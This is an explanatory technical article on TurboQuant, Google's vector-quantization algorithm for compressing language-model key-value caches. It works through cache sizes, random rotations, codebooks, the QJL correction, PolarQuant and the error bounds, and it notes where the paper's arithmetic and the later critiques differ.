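# TurboQuant: Google's algorithm for compressing the working memory of AI models

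## The key-value cache and what Google announced

TurboQuant is an algorithm that compresses vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, to a few bits per number. Four researchers from Google Research, Google DeepMind and New York University published it in April 2025. It is best known for compressing the key-value cache, the working memory a language model fills while it reads a prompt and writes an answer. It is also used for vector search, in which a database finds the items whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. The algorithm got little public attention until 24 March 2026, when Google Research promoted it in a blog post as a way to shrink the cache at least sixfold without losing accuracy.

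### How a language model uses its cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What are KV caches really?* (Lockwood, 2026) splits a model's work on a request into two phases that any chatbot user can observe. The first, prefill, is the pause before the answer begins, when the model processes the whole prompt. The second, decode, is a loop in which the model predicts one token, appends it to the text, processes it and predicts the next, until it predicts that the text is over.

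Every prediction draws on all the earlier tokens, and the mechanism that brings them in is attention. In each attention layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Zandieh, Daliri and Han (2024), in *QJL*, an earlier paper in the same line of work as TurboQuant, set out what happens when the model has reached token n:

1. The model takes the inner product of the newest query, q_n, with the key k_i of every token so far. An inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so it is large when long vectors point the same way. This number is the attention score of token i.
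2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The model multiplies each value v_i by its weight and adds them all up. The sum goes on to the rest of the network.

Steps 1 and 3 always need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change once computed, and the model stores them in the cache. It doesn't store queries, because each query is used only in the step that produced it. Lockwood points out that without the cache, the user would sit through the prefill pause again before every token, and the pause would lengthen as the text grew.

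The cache saves computation but takes up memory and adds memory traffic. To generate each token during decoding, the chip must load the entire cache from its main memory, then do a modest amount of arithmetic on it. On AI accelerators, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, expensive kind mounted beside the processor. Reading memory faster therefore speeds up decoding, while prefill benefits from more computing power. In *SealKV*, a December 2026 paper on a newer compression method, Balın (2026) calls the cache the dominant cost of serving language models because of long contexts and AI agents that work through many steps.

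### How large the cache becomes

For a model with standard attention, the size of the cache follows from six numbers:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Layers are the successive stages of the network, each with its own keys and values. Within a layer, several units called heads run attention in parallel, and the head dimension is the number of coordinates in each head's vectors.

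Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that also appears in Google's tests of TurboQuant, makes a convenient example. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives its 8-billion-parameter model 32 layers and 8 key-value heads. The head dimension is 128 and the longest context is 131,072 tokens, according to the model configurations in *CompKV* (2026), a paper on selecting cache entries. The usual uncompressed cache holds numbers in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, so each takes 2 bytes. One token then adds

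2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

and a full context of 131,072 tokens fills 16 GiB. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a GiB is 1,024 × 1,024 KiB.) The model's own weights, 8 billion numbers at 2 bytes each, take up about 15 GiB. One long conversation can thus need as much memory as the model itself.

A server can share one copy of the weights among all its users, but each active conversation needs its own cache, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains. Eight users with full contexts would need 128 GiB of cache for this small model. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of requests a server can handle at once. Real memory use tends to be somewhat higher than the formula's result, because serving software adds padding and buffers.

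Model designers have been working on the other factors in the formula for years. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. This is called grouped-query attention, and without it the 16 GiB cache would take 64 GiB. Other designs keep only recent tokens in some layers, reuse one layer's cache in another, or store a compact vector from which the model can recover keys and values. Raschka has calculated how much one token adds to the cache in many models, assuming 16-bit numbers, and the amounts vary widely.

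| Model | Cache added per token | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 850 KiB | Most layers keep only a window of recent tokens, so the total stops growing at this rate once the window is full |
| Qwen3 8B | 144 KiB | Grouped-query attention |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 KiB | Grouped-query attention |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.6 KiB | Compact joint vector in place of separate keys and values |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 24 KiB | Only 12 of 48 layers have a growing cache |
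| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 3.1 KiB | Compressed cache shared across layers; excludes a fixed-size store of recent tokens |

TurboQuant reduces the last factor, the bytes per number. It requires no change to the model and can in principle be combined with the designs in the table.

### Quantization and its overhead

Quantizing a number means replacing it with the nearest entry in a short fixed list and storing only that entry's position. The list is called the codebook, and its entries are called centroids. A position stored in b bits can take 2^b values, so 3 bits allow a codebook of eight centroids.

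*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantizer that maps a vector of d real numbers to a string of B = b × d bits, and a reverse map that rebuilds an approximate vector from the string. The bit-width b is the average number of bits per coordinate, so it need not be a whole number. If half the coordinates use 3 bits and half use 4, the bit-width is 3.5. One key in one head of Llama-3.1-8B has 128 coordinates, which take 2,048 bits in BF16 and 384 bits at a bit-width of 3.

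Two common measures describe how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. Mean squared error is the expected squared distance between the original vector x and its reconstruction x̃, written E‖x − x̃‖². Inner product error is the expected squared difference between ⟨y, x⟩ and ⟨y, x̃⟩, where y is some other vector, such as a query. An estimate of the inner product is unbiased if it is right on average. For keys, the inner product matters most because it is the attention score. Softmax exponentiates these scores, so a score that is 0.5 too high raises that token's weight by a factor of about 1.65 relative to the others.

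A codebook works only if it covers the range of the numbers, and that range varies from one part of the cache to another. The traditional solution is to split the data into small blocks and fit a grid to each. Suppose the numbers in a block run from −0.6 to 1.5. With 3 bits, the grid has eight levels, 0.3 apart, and 0.47 is rounded to 0.6. To recover the rounded values later, the system needs the block's lowest level (the zero point) and the step between levels (the scale). It must store both constants at full precision next to the compressed numbers.

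If the two constants stored with each block have 16 bits each, they add 1 bit per number in a block of 32 numbers and 2 bits in a block of 16. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), in the Google post *TurboQuant*, give the same overhead of 1 or 2 bits for most existing methods. A cache that is nominally at 3 bits per number then occupies 4 or 5. Larger blocks would spread the constants over more numbers, but one grid would have to fit more varied numbers, so the rounding would be coarser.

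The system also has to compress keys and values immediately, because new ones arrive with every token. Many quantizers are first tuned on a sample of the data, which takes time and suits data that don't change. TurboQuant is an online, or data-oblivious, method, which means its codebook is ready before any data arrive. This is possible because TurboQuant first randomly rotates each vector, so the coordinates follow a known distribution whatever the original vector was.

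### From the first paper to the blog post

The work behind the announcement began almost two years earlier. Amir Zandieh, then an independent researcher, released QJL in June 2024 with Majid Daliri of New York University and Insu Han, who did the work at Yale before moving to Adobe Research. QJL, short for Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss, multiplies a key by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result, without storing zero points or scales. Zandieh, Daliri and Han already reported compressing the cache to 3 bits per number, which cut its memory use more than fivefold with no drop in accuracy.

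PolarQuant followed in February 2025. It describes each vector by angles and a length instead of ordinary coordinates. *Polar Quantizing KV Caches with Polar Transformation* (Han, Kacham and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 4.2-fold compression. By then Han had moved to KAIST, a university in South Korea, and Zandieh to Google Research, where co-authors Praneeth Kacham and Vahab Mirrokni also worked. The fifth author was Amin Karbasi of Yale.

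Zandieh and Mirrokni of Google Research, Daliri of New York University and Majid Hadian of Google DeepMind released the TurboQuant paper in April 2025. In the abstract, they claim "absolute quality neutrality" for the cache at 3.5 bits per channel and marginal degradation at 2.5 bits. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the compression at more than fivefold.

They submitted the paper in September 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, which accepted it in January 2026. Both dates come from Jianyang Gao's *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*. Gao is the first author of RaBitQ, an earlier quantization method, and is in dispute with the TurboQuant authors over credit. Zandieh and Mirrokni signed Google's post, which came out on 24 March 2026, a month before the conference met in Rio de Janeiro. They presented TurboQuant together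 with QJL and PolarQuant, and named Kacham, Hadian, Han, Daliri, and Google's Lars Gottesbüren and Rajesh Jayaram as collaborators.

### What the post claimed

Zandieh and Mirrokni made these claims about language models:

- TurboQuant reduces the memory of the key-value cache "by a factor of at least 6x". For a full Llama-3.1-8B context, that would bring 16 GiB down to 2.7 GiB or less. The figure accompanies results on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find one small fact in a very long text, and the post reports perfect scores on them.
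- It can quantize the cache "to just 3 bits" without "any compromise in model accuracy". Another passage in the post has the phrase "zero accuracy loss".
- With 4-bit keys it achieves "up to 8x performance increase over 32-bit unquantized keys" on Nvidia's H100 chips. The figure refers to the computation of attention scores.
- It requires no training or fine-tuning of the model.
- It adds negligible overhead at run time, and the models tested, Gemma and Mistral, ran faster with it than without.

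The two researchers claimed that, in vector search, TurboQuant finds the true best match more often than rival methods and greatly speeds up index building. They also described all three algorithms as provably efficient and close to theoretical lower limits. They wrote that a major application is easing the cache bottleneck "in models like Gemini", Google's family of language models.

### Why an eleven-month-old paper became news

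None of the three algorithms was new in March 2026, and the TurboQuant paper had been public for eleven months, but the post presented the work differently. The paper is theoretical, full of distortion bounds and proofs, and its abstract gives the cache results in bits per channel. The post had charts, everyday comparisons (the cache was a "digital cheat sheet") and round numbers for memory and speed, and it carried Google's name.

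Kaitchup's newsletter post *TurboQuant* (2026) attributes the attention the algorithm received to how better quantization gets into widely used software. The programs that run language models must support many models and many kinds of chip, and a compressed cache must not slow them down, so a new method needs momentum to be adopted. According to the post, that usually takes a major laboratory with a simple method and clear benchmark results, then a few influential people to spread the word, and TurboQuant had both.

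Gao estimates that the announcement drew tens of millions of views on social media. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a "software-only breakthrough" the day after Google's post. It called the sixfold reduction an average, whereas Google had called it a minimum. Investors also noticed, and shares in memory companies fell.

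## How TurboQuant compresses a vector, step by step

TurboQuant comes in two versions. TurboQuant-MSE minimizes the mean squared error of the restored vector. TurboQuant-prod runs TurboQuant-MSE with one fewer bit per coordinate and uses the remaining bit to remove a systematic error from inner products. Each version uses a random rotation and a codebook, which the system prepares once and applies to every vector.

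### Storing and restoring a vector

In the TurboQuant paper, Zandieh and Mirrokni build the rotation by filling a d × d matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution. They then make its columns perpendicular and of length 1, with a standard operation called QR decomposition. The result is the rotation matrix Π. With Π and a codebook of 2^b centroids in place, TurboQuant-MSE stores a vector x in four steps:

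1. Compute the length ‖x‖, store it as a floating-point number and divide x by it, so that the vector has length 1.
2. Multiply the vector by Π. The rotated vector y also has length 1.
3. For each coordinate of y, find the nearest centroid in the codebook.
4. Store the position of that centroid, which takes b bits.

To restore the vector, the system looks up the centroids and multiplies them by the transpose of Π, which reverses the rotation. It then multiplies the result by the stored length.

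Nearly all the loss comes from rounding to the nearest centroid. A rotation preserves distances, so rotating back doesn't change the squared error.

The system can compute attention without rotating every key back. Rotations preserve inner products, so a query has the same inner product with a restored key as the rotated query has with the key's centroids. The system can therefore rotate the query once and compare it directly with all the compressed keys. It can also add up the weighted values in rotated form and reverse the rotation once, on the sum.

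### Why one codebook suits every vector

A small codebook works badly when one coordinate is far larger than the others, as in (10, 1, 0, −1). A simple rotation for four coordinates first flips some signs at random. If it flips only the second, the vector becomes (10, −1, 0, −1). The rotation then adds up the four numbers with four different patterns of plus and minus signs and halves each total, which gives (4, 6, 5, 5). The vector's length is unchanged, since the squares still add up to 102, but the rotation has spread the large coordinate over all four positions.

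A full random rotation goes further. It sends any vector of length 1 to a random point on the unit sphere, with no part of the sphere more likely than another. The starting vector makes no difference, so the distribution of each coordinate depends only on the dimension d. Its density at the value t is

f(t) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction at the front only makes the total probability equal to 1. The formula describes a Beta distribution, shifted and stretched to run from −1 to 1.

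*Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (D'Alberto, 2026) derives the formula from geometry. If one coordinate equals t, the squares of the others must add up to 1 − t², so the possible points form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), with one dimension fewer. The area of that sphere is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). Correcting for the slope of the large sphere's surface means dividing by √(1 − t²), which leaves the exponent (d−3)/2. On an ordinary globe, with d = 3, the exponent is zero, so a random point is equally likely to lie at any height between the poles. With d = 128, the exponent is 62.5, and the density at t = 0.25 is below 2% of the density at zero.

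Each coordinate has a variance of 1/d, because the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution. For d = 128, the standard deviation is 1/√128, or about 0.088.

As d grows, the distribution approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/d. In D'Alberto's histograms, the coordinates cluster at the extremes for d = 2, form a mild bell curve for d = 8 and look normal for d = 1,024. *OrbitQuant* (2026), which adapts TurboQuant to image and video generators, treats the normal approximation as accurate from d = 64 upwards. Llama-3.1-8B has a head dimension of 128, well within that range.

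For separate rounding to work well, the coordinates must also be nearly independent, meaning that knowing one reveals little about the others. Otherwise, rounding several together could be more accurate. In high dimensions, the rotated coordinates are close to independent, though not exactly, because their squares must add up to 1. TurboQuant can therefore round each one separately, which suits chips that perform many identical operations in parallel.

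The mathematics describes one vector under a freshly drawn rotation, but in practice a system draws one rotation and uses it for all vectors. D'Alberto points out that a fixed rotation can't turn a clustered set of vectors into an evenly spread one. If all keys pointed in almost the same direction, the rotated keys would too, and their first coordinates would be almost equal.

Measurements on real keys suggest that this problem is modest. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) reports a divergence of only 0.0005 between the coordinates of rotated keys and the ideal distribution, where zero is a perfect match. *UltraQuant* (2026), which describes an optimized 4-bit version of TurboQuant, found more room for improvement, as refitting the 16 centroids to real keys lowered the mean squared error by 10.3%. Without rotation, the error was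 about 2.3 times as high as with it, even when the centroids were tuned to the model.

### How the Lloyd-Max method finds the codebook

Once the distribution is known, TurboQuant chooses the codebook by placing 2^b centroids on the number line so that the expected squared distance from a coordinate to its nearest centroid is as small as possible. In the best placement, each boundary between neighbouring centroids lies halfway between them, and each centroid is the average of the coordinates that fall within its boundaries.

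The Lloyd-Max method starts from a guess and applies the two conditions in turn until the numbers stop changing. Multiplying the coordinates by √d first is convenient because it gives them a variance of 1. For a 2-bit codebook, suppose the guess is ±0.5 and ±1.5. The boundary on the positive side is then 1. A standard normal variable averages 0.460 between 0 and 1, and 1.525 above 1, so these become the new centroids. The boundary moves to 0.99, and the next round gives 0.457 and 1.519. The values settle at 0.453 and 1.510.

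With 1 bit, the only boundary is at zero, by symmetry. The positive centroid is the average of the positive half of a standard normal distribution, which is √(2/π), or 0.798. The values below for 1 and 2 bits come from Zandieh and Mirrokni, and those for 3 bits come from *PolyKV* (2026), a paper on sharing a compressed cache among several AI agents.

| Bits per coordinate | Centroids, to be divided by √d |
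|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.798 |
| 2 | ±0.453, ±1.510 |
| 3 | ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344, ±2.152 |

The centroids lie closer together near zero, where most coordinates fall. In the 3-bit codebook, the two innermost centroids are 0.49 apart, and the two outermost on each side are 0.81 apart.

Suppose one rotated coordinate is 0.05 in a vector with d = 128. The system multiplies it by √128 (about 11.31) to get 0.566. The nearest 2-bit centroid is 0.453, so the system stores that centroid's index. To restore the coordinate, it divides 0.453 by 11.31 and gets 0.040. If the original vector had length 20, the coordinate was 1.0 before compression and is 0.80 after restoration.

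With 3 bits, the nearest centroid to 0.566 is 0.756, and the restored coordinate is 0.067. This is further from 0.05 than the 2-bit result. An extra bit reduces the average error, but it doesn't improve every coordinate.

Zandieh and Mirrokni computed codebooks for a range of useful bit-widths once and stored them.

### A faster rotation

Multiplying a vector of 128 coordinates by a full matrix takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications. Programs therefore often use a randomized Hadamard transform instead, as Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues note in *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms*. The four-coordinate example above used one. The transform flips signs at random, then repeatedly replaces pairs of coordinates with their sum and difference. For 128 coordinates, it needs seven rounds of 128 additions or subtractions, 896 in all, and a final division by √128.

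The coordinates no longer follow the Beta distribution for every input. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transform is about as accurate as a full rotation in practice, except on inputs chosen to defeat it.

A vector with a single nonzero coordinate shows how this can happen. The transform turns it into 128 coordinates, each +0.088 or −0.088. Multiplying by √128 makes them ±1. The boundary in the 2-bit codebook is at 0.98, so every coordinate is rounded to ±1.51. The restored vector points in the right direction but is 51% too long. Its squared error is 0.26 for a vector of length 1, more than twice the average under a full random rotation. A second Hadamard transform with new random signs would mix the equal coordinates and largely remove the problem.

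### How many bits a vector takes

At 3 bits per coordinate, a vector with d = 128 takes 384 bits, and storing its length in another 16 bits brings the total to 400. That is 5.1 times smaller than the 2,048 bits it takes in BF16. All vectors share the codebook and the rotation, so these add almost nothing per vector.

The length adds one eighth of a bit per coordinate, whereas the constants in block-wise methods usually add 1 or 2 bits. Zandieh and Mirrokni call for floating-point lengths but don't specify a format. D'Alberto uses a 32-bit length, which makes the total 416 bits and the ratio 4.9.

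If the starting point is BF16, TurboQuant-MSE at 3 bits per coordinate falls short of the sixfold reduction in Google's announcement. A sixfold reduction would leave 341 bits per vector. Storing the vector's length takes 16 of those, which leaves about 2.5 bits per coordinate.

The positions could take up slightly less space, because some centroids occur more often than others. With the 2-bit codebook, each inner centroid receives about 34% of the coordinates and each outer one about 16%. Giving common positions shorter codes would save around 5% at a bit-width of 4, where Zandieh and Mirrokni found the largest gain. They left this step out to keep the algorithm simple and fast.

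### Why TurboQuant-MSE shrinks inner products

The codebook that minimizes squared error makes inner products with restored vectors too small on average. This is easiest to see with 1 bit per coordinate. A rotated coordinate has an average absolute value of 0.798/√d, and the system restores it as 0.798/√d with the same sign. The product of the original and restored coordinates therefore averages 0.798²/d, or 0.637/d. Adding up all d coordinates gives an average inner product of 0.637 between a vector of length 1 and its restored version, when the correct value is 1.

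For any query y, this shortfall makes the expected inner product 2/π (about 0.637) times the true one. Because the rotation is random, errors at right angles to the original vector are equally likely to point in any of those directions, so they cancel on average and only the shrinkage along the vector remains.

More bits reduce the bias. For a vector of length 1, the factor is 1 minus the mean squared error, because each centroid is the average of its interval. With the errors Zandieh and Mirrokni report, inner products come out about 12% too small at 2 bits, 3% at 3 bits and 1% at 4 bits.

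Shrinking all attention scores by the same factor makes the weights more even. Multiplying scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 0.637 changes their weights from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15, so the most relevant token loses influence. Zandieh and Mirrokni also consider unbiased inner products essential for vector search, although multiplying the inner products of all stored vectors by the same factor would leave their ranking unchanged.

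One remedy is to rescale the restored vector, as an earlier method called EDEN does. TurboQuant-prod instead estimates what the rounding lost and adds it back.

### TurboQuant-prod and the QJL bit

With a budget of b bits per coordinate, TurboQuant-prod works on a vector x of length 1 as follows:

1. Compress x with TurboQuant-MSE at b − 1 bits per coordinate.
2. Restore it and subtract the result from x. The difference is the residual r.
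3. Multiply r by a second random matrix S, whose d × d entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
4. Store the sign of each of the d resulting numbers, which takes one bit per coordinate.
5. Store the length of the residual, ‖r‖.

Steps 3 and 4 are the QJL method, which originally compressed whole keys and let the user choose the number of signs per key. In TurboQuant-prod, it compresses only the residual and uses as many signs as there are coordinates.

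To compute an inner product with a query y, the system adds two numbers. One is the ordinary inner product of y with the vector that TurboQuant-MSE restored. The other estimates the inner product of y with the residual:

estimate of ⟨y, r⟩ = (√(π/2) / d) · ‖r‖ · ⟨S y, sign(S r)⟩

The system combines the stored signs with the full-precision query y. For each row s of S, it multiplies the product of s and y by the stored sign, which is positive if r points with s and negative if r points against it. Each row gives a rough estimate, and averaging over d rows reduces the noise.

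Zandieh and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average. The argument follows a single row s:

- Split the query into a part parallel to r and a part perpendicular to it.
- The perpendicular part contributes nothing on average. Its product with s is a normal variable with mean zero, and it is independent of the sign of ⟨s, r⟩.
- The parallel part is r multiplied by ⟨y, r⟩/‖r‖². Its product with s, multiplied by the sign of ⟨s, r⟩, is ⟨y, r⟩/‖r‖² times the absolute value of ⟨s, r⟩.
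- That absolute value averages √(2/π) · ‖r‖, because ⟨s, r⟩ is normal with standard deviation ‖r‖. The row's average contribution is therefore √(2/π) · ⟨y, r⟩/‖r‖.
- Multiplying by √(π/2) · ‖r‖ leaves exactly ⟨y, r⟩.

The factor √(π/2) makes up for the magnitude that the signs discard. This works only if the query stays unquantized. The signs of both vectors alone give an unbiased estimate of the angle between them, but an inner product requires the cosine of that angle, and the cosine of a noisy estimate is biased.

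The inner product of y with the restored vector is ⟨y, x − r⟩, and the QJL estimate is ⟨y, r⟩ on average, so their sum is ⟨y, x⟩ on average. D'Alberto notes that this holds however inaccurate the rounding is. More accurate rounding makes the residual shorter, which reduces the noise in the QJL estimate. After 2-bit rounding, the residual is typically about a third as long as the original vector.

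"On average" means over many possible draws of S. A system draws S only once, so the estimate for any particular key and query has a fixed error. In their QJL software, Zandieh and colleagues made the rows of S perpendicular, which almost always improved the results.

The QJL bit leaves one fewer bit for rounding, so at a total of 3 bits, TurboQuant-prod rounds with four centroids instead of the eight in TurboQuant-MSE. It must also store a second length. The table gives the total size of a vector with d = 128 and 16-bit lengths, with the reduction from BF16 in brackets.

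| Bits per coordinate | TurboQuant-MSE | TurboQuant-prod |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 bits (7.5×) | 288 bits (7.1×) |
| 3 | 400 bits (5.1×) | 416 bits (4.9×) |
| 4 | 528 bits (3.9×) | 544 bits (3.8×) |

The name TurboQuant and a bit-width therefore don't fully identify a method. *Read What Matters* (2026), a paper on cache quantization that adapts to the query, argues that comparisons must specify the version and count the extra data it stores. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, left QJL out of their version because several groups found that its noise harmed attention.

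### PolarQuant and Google's description of the algorithm

In Google's post, Zandieh and Mirrokni call the first stage of TurboQuant "the PolarQuant method", but PolarQuant is a separate algorithm. Both begin with a random rotation. PolarQuant then converts the vector into angles, while the algorithm in the TurboQuant paper rounds the rotated vector's Cartesian coordinates, as described above.

The conversion works on pairs of coordinates. In the vector (3, 4, 5, 12), the pair (3, 4) becomes a radius of 5 and an angle of 53.1 degrees, and the pair (5, 12) becomes a radius of 13 and an angle of 67.4 degrees. PolarQuant then treats the two radii, 5 and 13, as a new pair, which gives a radius of 13.9 and an angle of 69.0 degrees. The four coordinates have become three angles and one radius. For d coordinates, where d is a power of two, the procedure gives d − 1 angles and one radius, which is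 the length of the vector.

Random rotation makes the distribution of the angles predictable, as it does for the coordinates in TurboQuant. Angles from the first round of pairing are spread evenly over the full circle. Later angles lie between 0 and 90 degrees, because radii are never negative, and they cluster more tightly around 45 degrees with each round. PolarQuant can therefore round angles to a fixed codebook without storing a scale and zero point for each block.

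Han and colleagues' implementation stops after four rounds. Each block of 16 coordinates then has one radius and 15 angles. The eight angles from the first round get 4 bits each, since they cover a range four times as wide, and the other seven get 2 bits each. With a 16-bit radius, a block takes 32 + 14 + 16 = 62 bits, or 3.875 bits per coordinate. A vector with d = 128 takes 496 bits, which is between its sizes under TurboQuant-MSE at 3 and 4 bits.

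Han and colleagues also tested whether fitting the angle codebook to each prompt helps. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, the fitted codebook scored 48.37 on average and the precomputed one 48.29. Fitting the codebook raised the time to process a prompt of 16,384 tokens from 3.4 to 11.6 seconds. Such a small gain for so much extra time supports using a precomputed codebook, as TurboQuant does.

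The two algorithms share this principle, which may be why the post merges them. The TurboQuant paper treats them as separate algorithms and compares TurboQuant with PolarQuant and other methods in its tests. The post's wording has since spread to other explanations. For instance, the blogger shbhmrzd summarizes TurboQuant in *TurboQuant and Vector Quantization* as random rotation, polar coordinates and a 1-bit correction. A programmer who followed that summary would build a different algorithm from the one in the paper.

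### Outlier channels

For the cache, Zandieh and Mirrokni add a step that isn't part of either basic algorithm. A channel is one coordinate position, such as the 17th number in every key of a given head, and some channels have much larger numbers than the rest. In the language model Llama 2, Zandieh and colleagues found no significant outliers in the early layers, but in the deeper layers about four channels had visibly larger values. They were the same channels for every token.

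The TurboQuant paper splits the channels into an outlier group and a regular group. It applies a separate instance of TurboQuant to each and gives the outliers more bits. Rotating all the channels together would also handle the outliers, but it would mix their values with those of the other channels, so every coordinate would need the same precision.

Suppose 32 of 128 channels account for 90% of a key's squared length. With 2 bits for every channel, the mean squared error is about 0.117 times the squared length. With 3 bits for the 32 large channels and 2 for the others, it is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.117, or about 0.039. This split cuts the error to a third while adding an average of a quarter of a bit per coordinate. If the squared length were spread evenly over the channels, the same split would reduce the error only to about 0.095.

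Zandieh and Mirrokni describe their 2.5-bit setting as this split of 32 channels at 3 bits and 96 at 2, but their arithmetic is wrong. The positions take 32 × 3 + 96 × 2 = 288 bits, or 2.25 bits per coordinate. Adding two 16-bit lengths, one for each group, would make 320 bits, or exactly 2.5 per coordinate, but the paper's calculation doesn't include them. At 320 bits, a vector is 6.4 times smaller than in BF16. They use a different ratio of outlier to regular channels for the 3.5-bit setting but don't give the numbers.

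Splitting the channels makes the method less independent of the data. The codebooks still need no tuning, but the outlier channels have to be identified. Zandieh and colleagues did this for QJL while the model was processing the prompt. The split also complicates the rotation, because each group needs its own. The usual fast Hadamard transform works only when the number of coordinates is a power of two, so it can rotate a group of 32 channels but not one of 96.

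## What the mathematical proofs guarantee

Two of the three theorems in the TurboQuant paper give upper limits on the errors of TurboQuant-MSE and TurboQuant-prod, and the third gives a lower limit on the error of any method that uses the same number of bits. All three are stated for vectors of length 1. For longer vectors, the squared errors grow with the square of the length.

- TurboQuant-MSE at b bits per coordinate has a mean squared error of at most (√3π/2) / 4^b. The constant √3π/2 is about 2.72.
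- TurboQuant-prod at b bits gives unbiased inner products with any query y. Their expected squared error is at most √3π² · ‖y‖² / (d · 4^b), and √3π² is about 17.1.
- For any method at b bits, there is a vector x whose mean squared error is at least 1/4^b. There is also a query y of length 1 for which the expected squared error of the inner product is at least 1/(d · 4^b).

Each extra bit cuts the squared error to about a quarter. The upper limits on the average error apply to every input vector because the average is taken over the algorithm's random draws, not over the data.

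### The error of one coordinate, times d

The proof for TurboQuant-MSE reduces the error of the whole vector to the error of a single coordinate. Since rotations preserve distances, the squared error of the restored vector equals the sum of the squared rounding errors of the d rotated coordinates. All the coordinates follow the same distribution, so the expected total is d times the expected squared error of one coordinate. This step doesn't require the coordinates to be independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are related.

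For 1 to 4 bits, Zandieh and Mirrokni calculated the error of one coordinate numerically. For more bits, they used a formula that Panter and Dite published in 1951. With many centroids, each interval is so narrow that the probability density hardly changes within it. A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width w has a mean squared distance of w²/12 from the middle. The best codebook packs its centroids in proportion to the cube root of the density f, and its error is

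(1/12) · (∫ f(t)^(1/3) dt)³ / 4^b

For a normal distribution with variance 1/d, this comes to (√3π/2) / (d · 4^b). Multiplying by d gives the limit in the theorem.

### What the QJL bit adds to the proof

For TurboQuant-prod, the proof starts by holding the result of the rounding stage fixed. The residual r is then a fixed vector, and the only randomness left is in the QJL matrix S. The estimate of ⟨y, x⟩ is unbiased, as explained earlier, so its only error is the QJL noise. One row of S gives an estimate with a variance of at most (π/2) · ‖y‖² · ‖r‖². Averaging over d independent rows divides this by d:

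expected squared error ≤ (π/2) · ‖y‖² · ‖r‖² / d

The last step averages over the rounding stage. The average of ‖r‖² is the mean squared error of TurboQuant-MSE at b − 1 bits, which is at most 4 · (√3π/2) / 4^b. Multiplying by π/2 gives the constant √3π².

### Why no method can do much better

A quantizer that uses b bits for each of a vector's d coordinates can restore vectors to at most 2^(bd) different points. The volume within distance r of a point is roughly proportional to r^d, so putting a point within r of every vector takes about (1/r)^d points. With only 2^(bd) points, the squared distance r² can't be much smaller than 1/4^b.

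Zandieh and Mirrokni make this precise with Shannon's lower bound, a result from information theory. If x is a random vector and a method stores it in B bits, the mean squared error is at least

d/(2πe) · 2^((2/d) · (h(x) − B))

where the entropy h(x) measures how widely the distribution spreads. They choose vectors spread evenly over the unit sphere and use the logarithm of the sphere's surface area as the entropy. The result is 2^(−2B/d), which equals 1/4^b.

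This applies to a fixed quantizer and random vectors, but the theorem is about randomized quantizers and the worst vector. Yao's minimax principle connects the two. A randomized quantizer is a random choice among fixed ones. If each fixed quantizer has an average error of at least 1/4^b over the sphere, so does the randomized one, and at least one vector must have an error as large as the average. For inner products, the proof splits the squared error into its d coordinates. At least one coordinate must have at least 1/d of the total, and the error in that coordinate equals the error in the inner product with a vector that has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere.

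*Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (Ann, Lee and Oh, 2026) identifies a flaw in the entropy step. Shannon's formula needs the entropy in d-dimensional space, but the surface of a sphere has no d-dimensional volume, so the entropy isn't finite. The published limit is wrong on a circle, where d = 2. One bit per coordinate allows four points, and four evenly spaced points just inside the circle give a mean squared error of 0.19, below the supposed minimum of 0.25.

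Ann and colleagues replace the limit 1/4^b with c_d / 4^(bd/(d−1)), where c_d is 0.936 for d = 100 and 0.991 for d = 1,000. At d = 100 and 3 bits, the corrected limit is about 10% lower than the original, so 1/4^b is still a good approximation for keys with 128 coordinates.

### Within 2.7 times the optimum, or 17

The table compares both versions of TurboQuant with the original lower limits. Zandieh and Mirrokni round the mean squared errors at 3 and 4 bits down to 0.03 and 0.009, so the table uses the more precise values from Ann and colleagues. For a query of length 1, each inner product error is π/2 times the mean squared error at one bit fewer, as in the proof.

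| Bits | Mean squared error, TurboQuant-MSE | Lower limit, 1/4^b | Ratio | Inner product error × d, TurboQuant-prod | Ratio to 1/4^b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.250 | 1.5 | 1.57 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.0625 | 1.9 | 0.57 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 0.0345 | 0.0156 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 | 2.4 | 0.054 | 13.9 |
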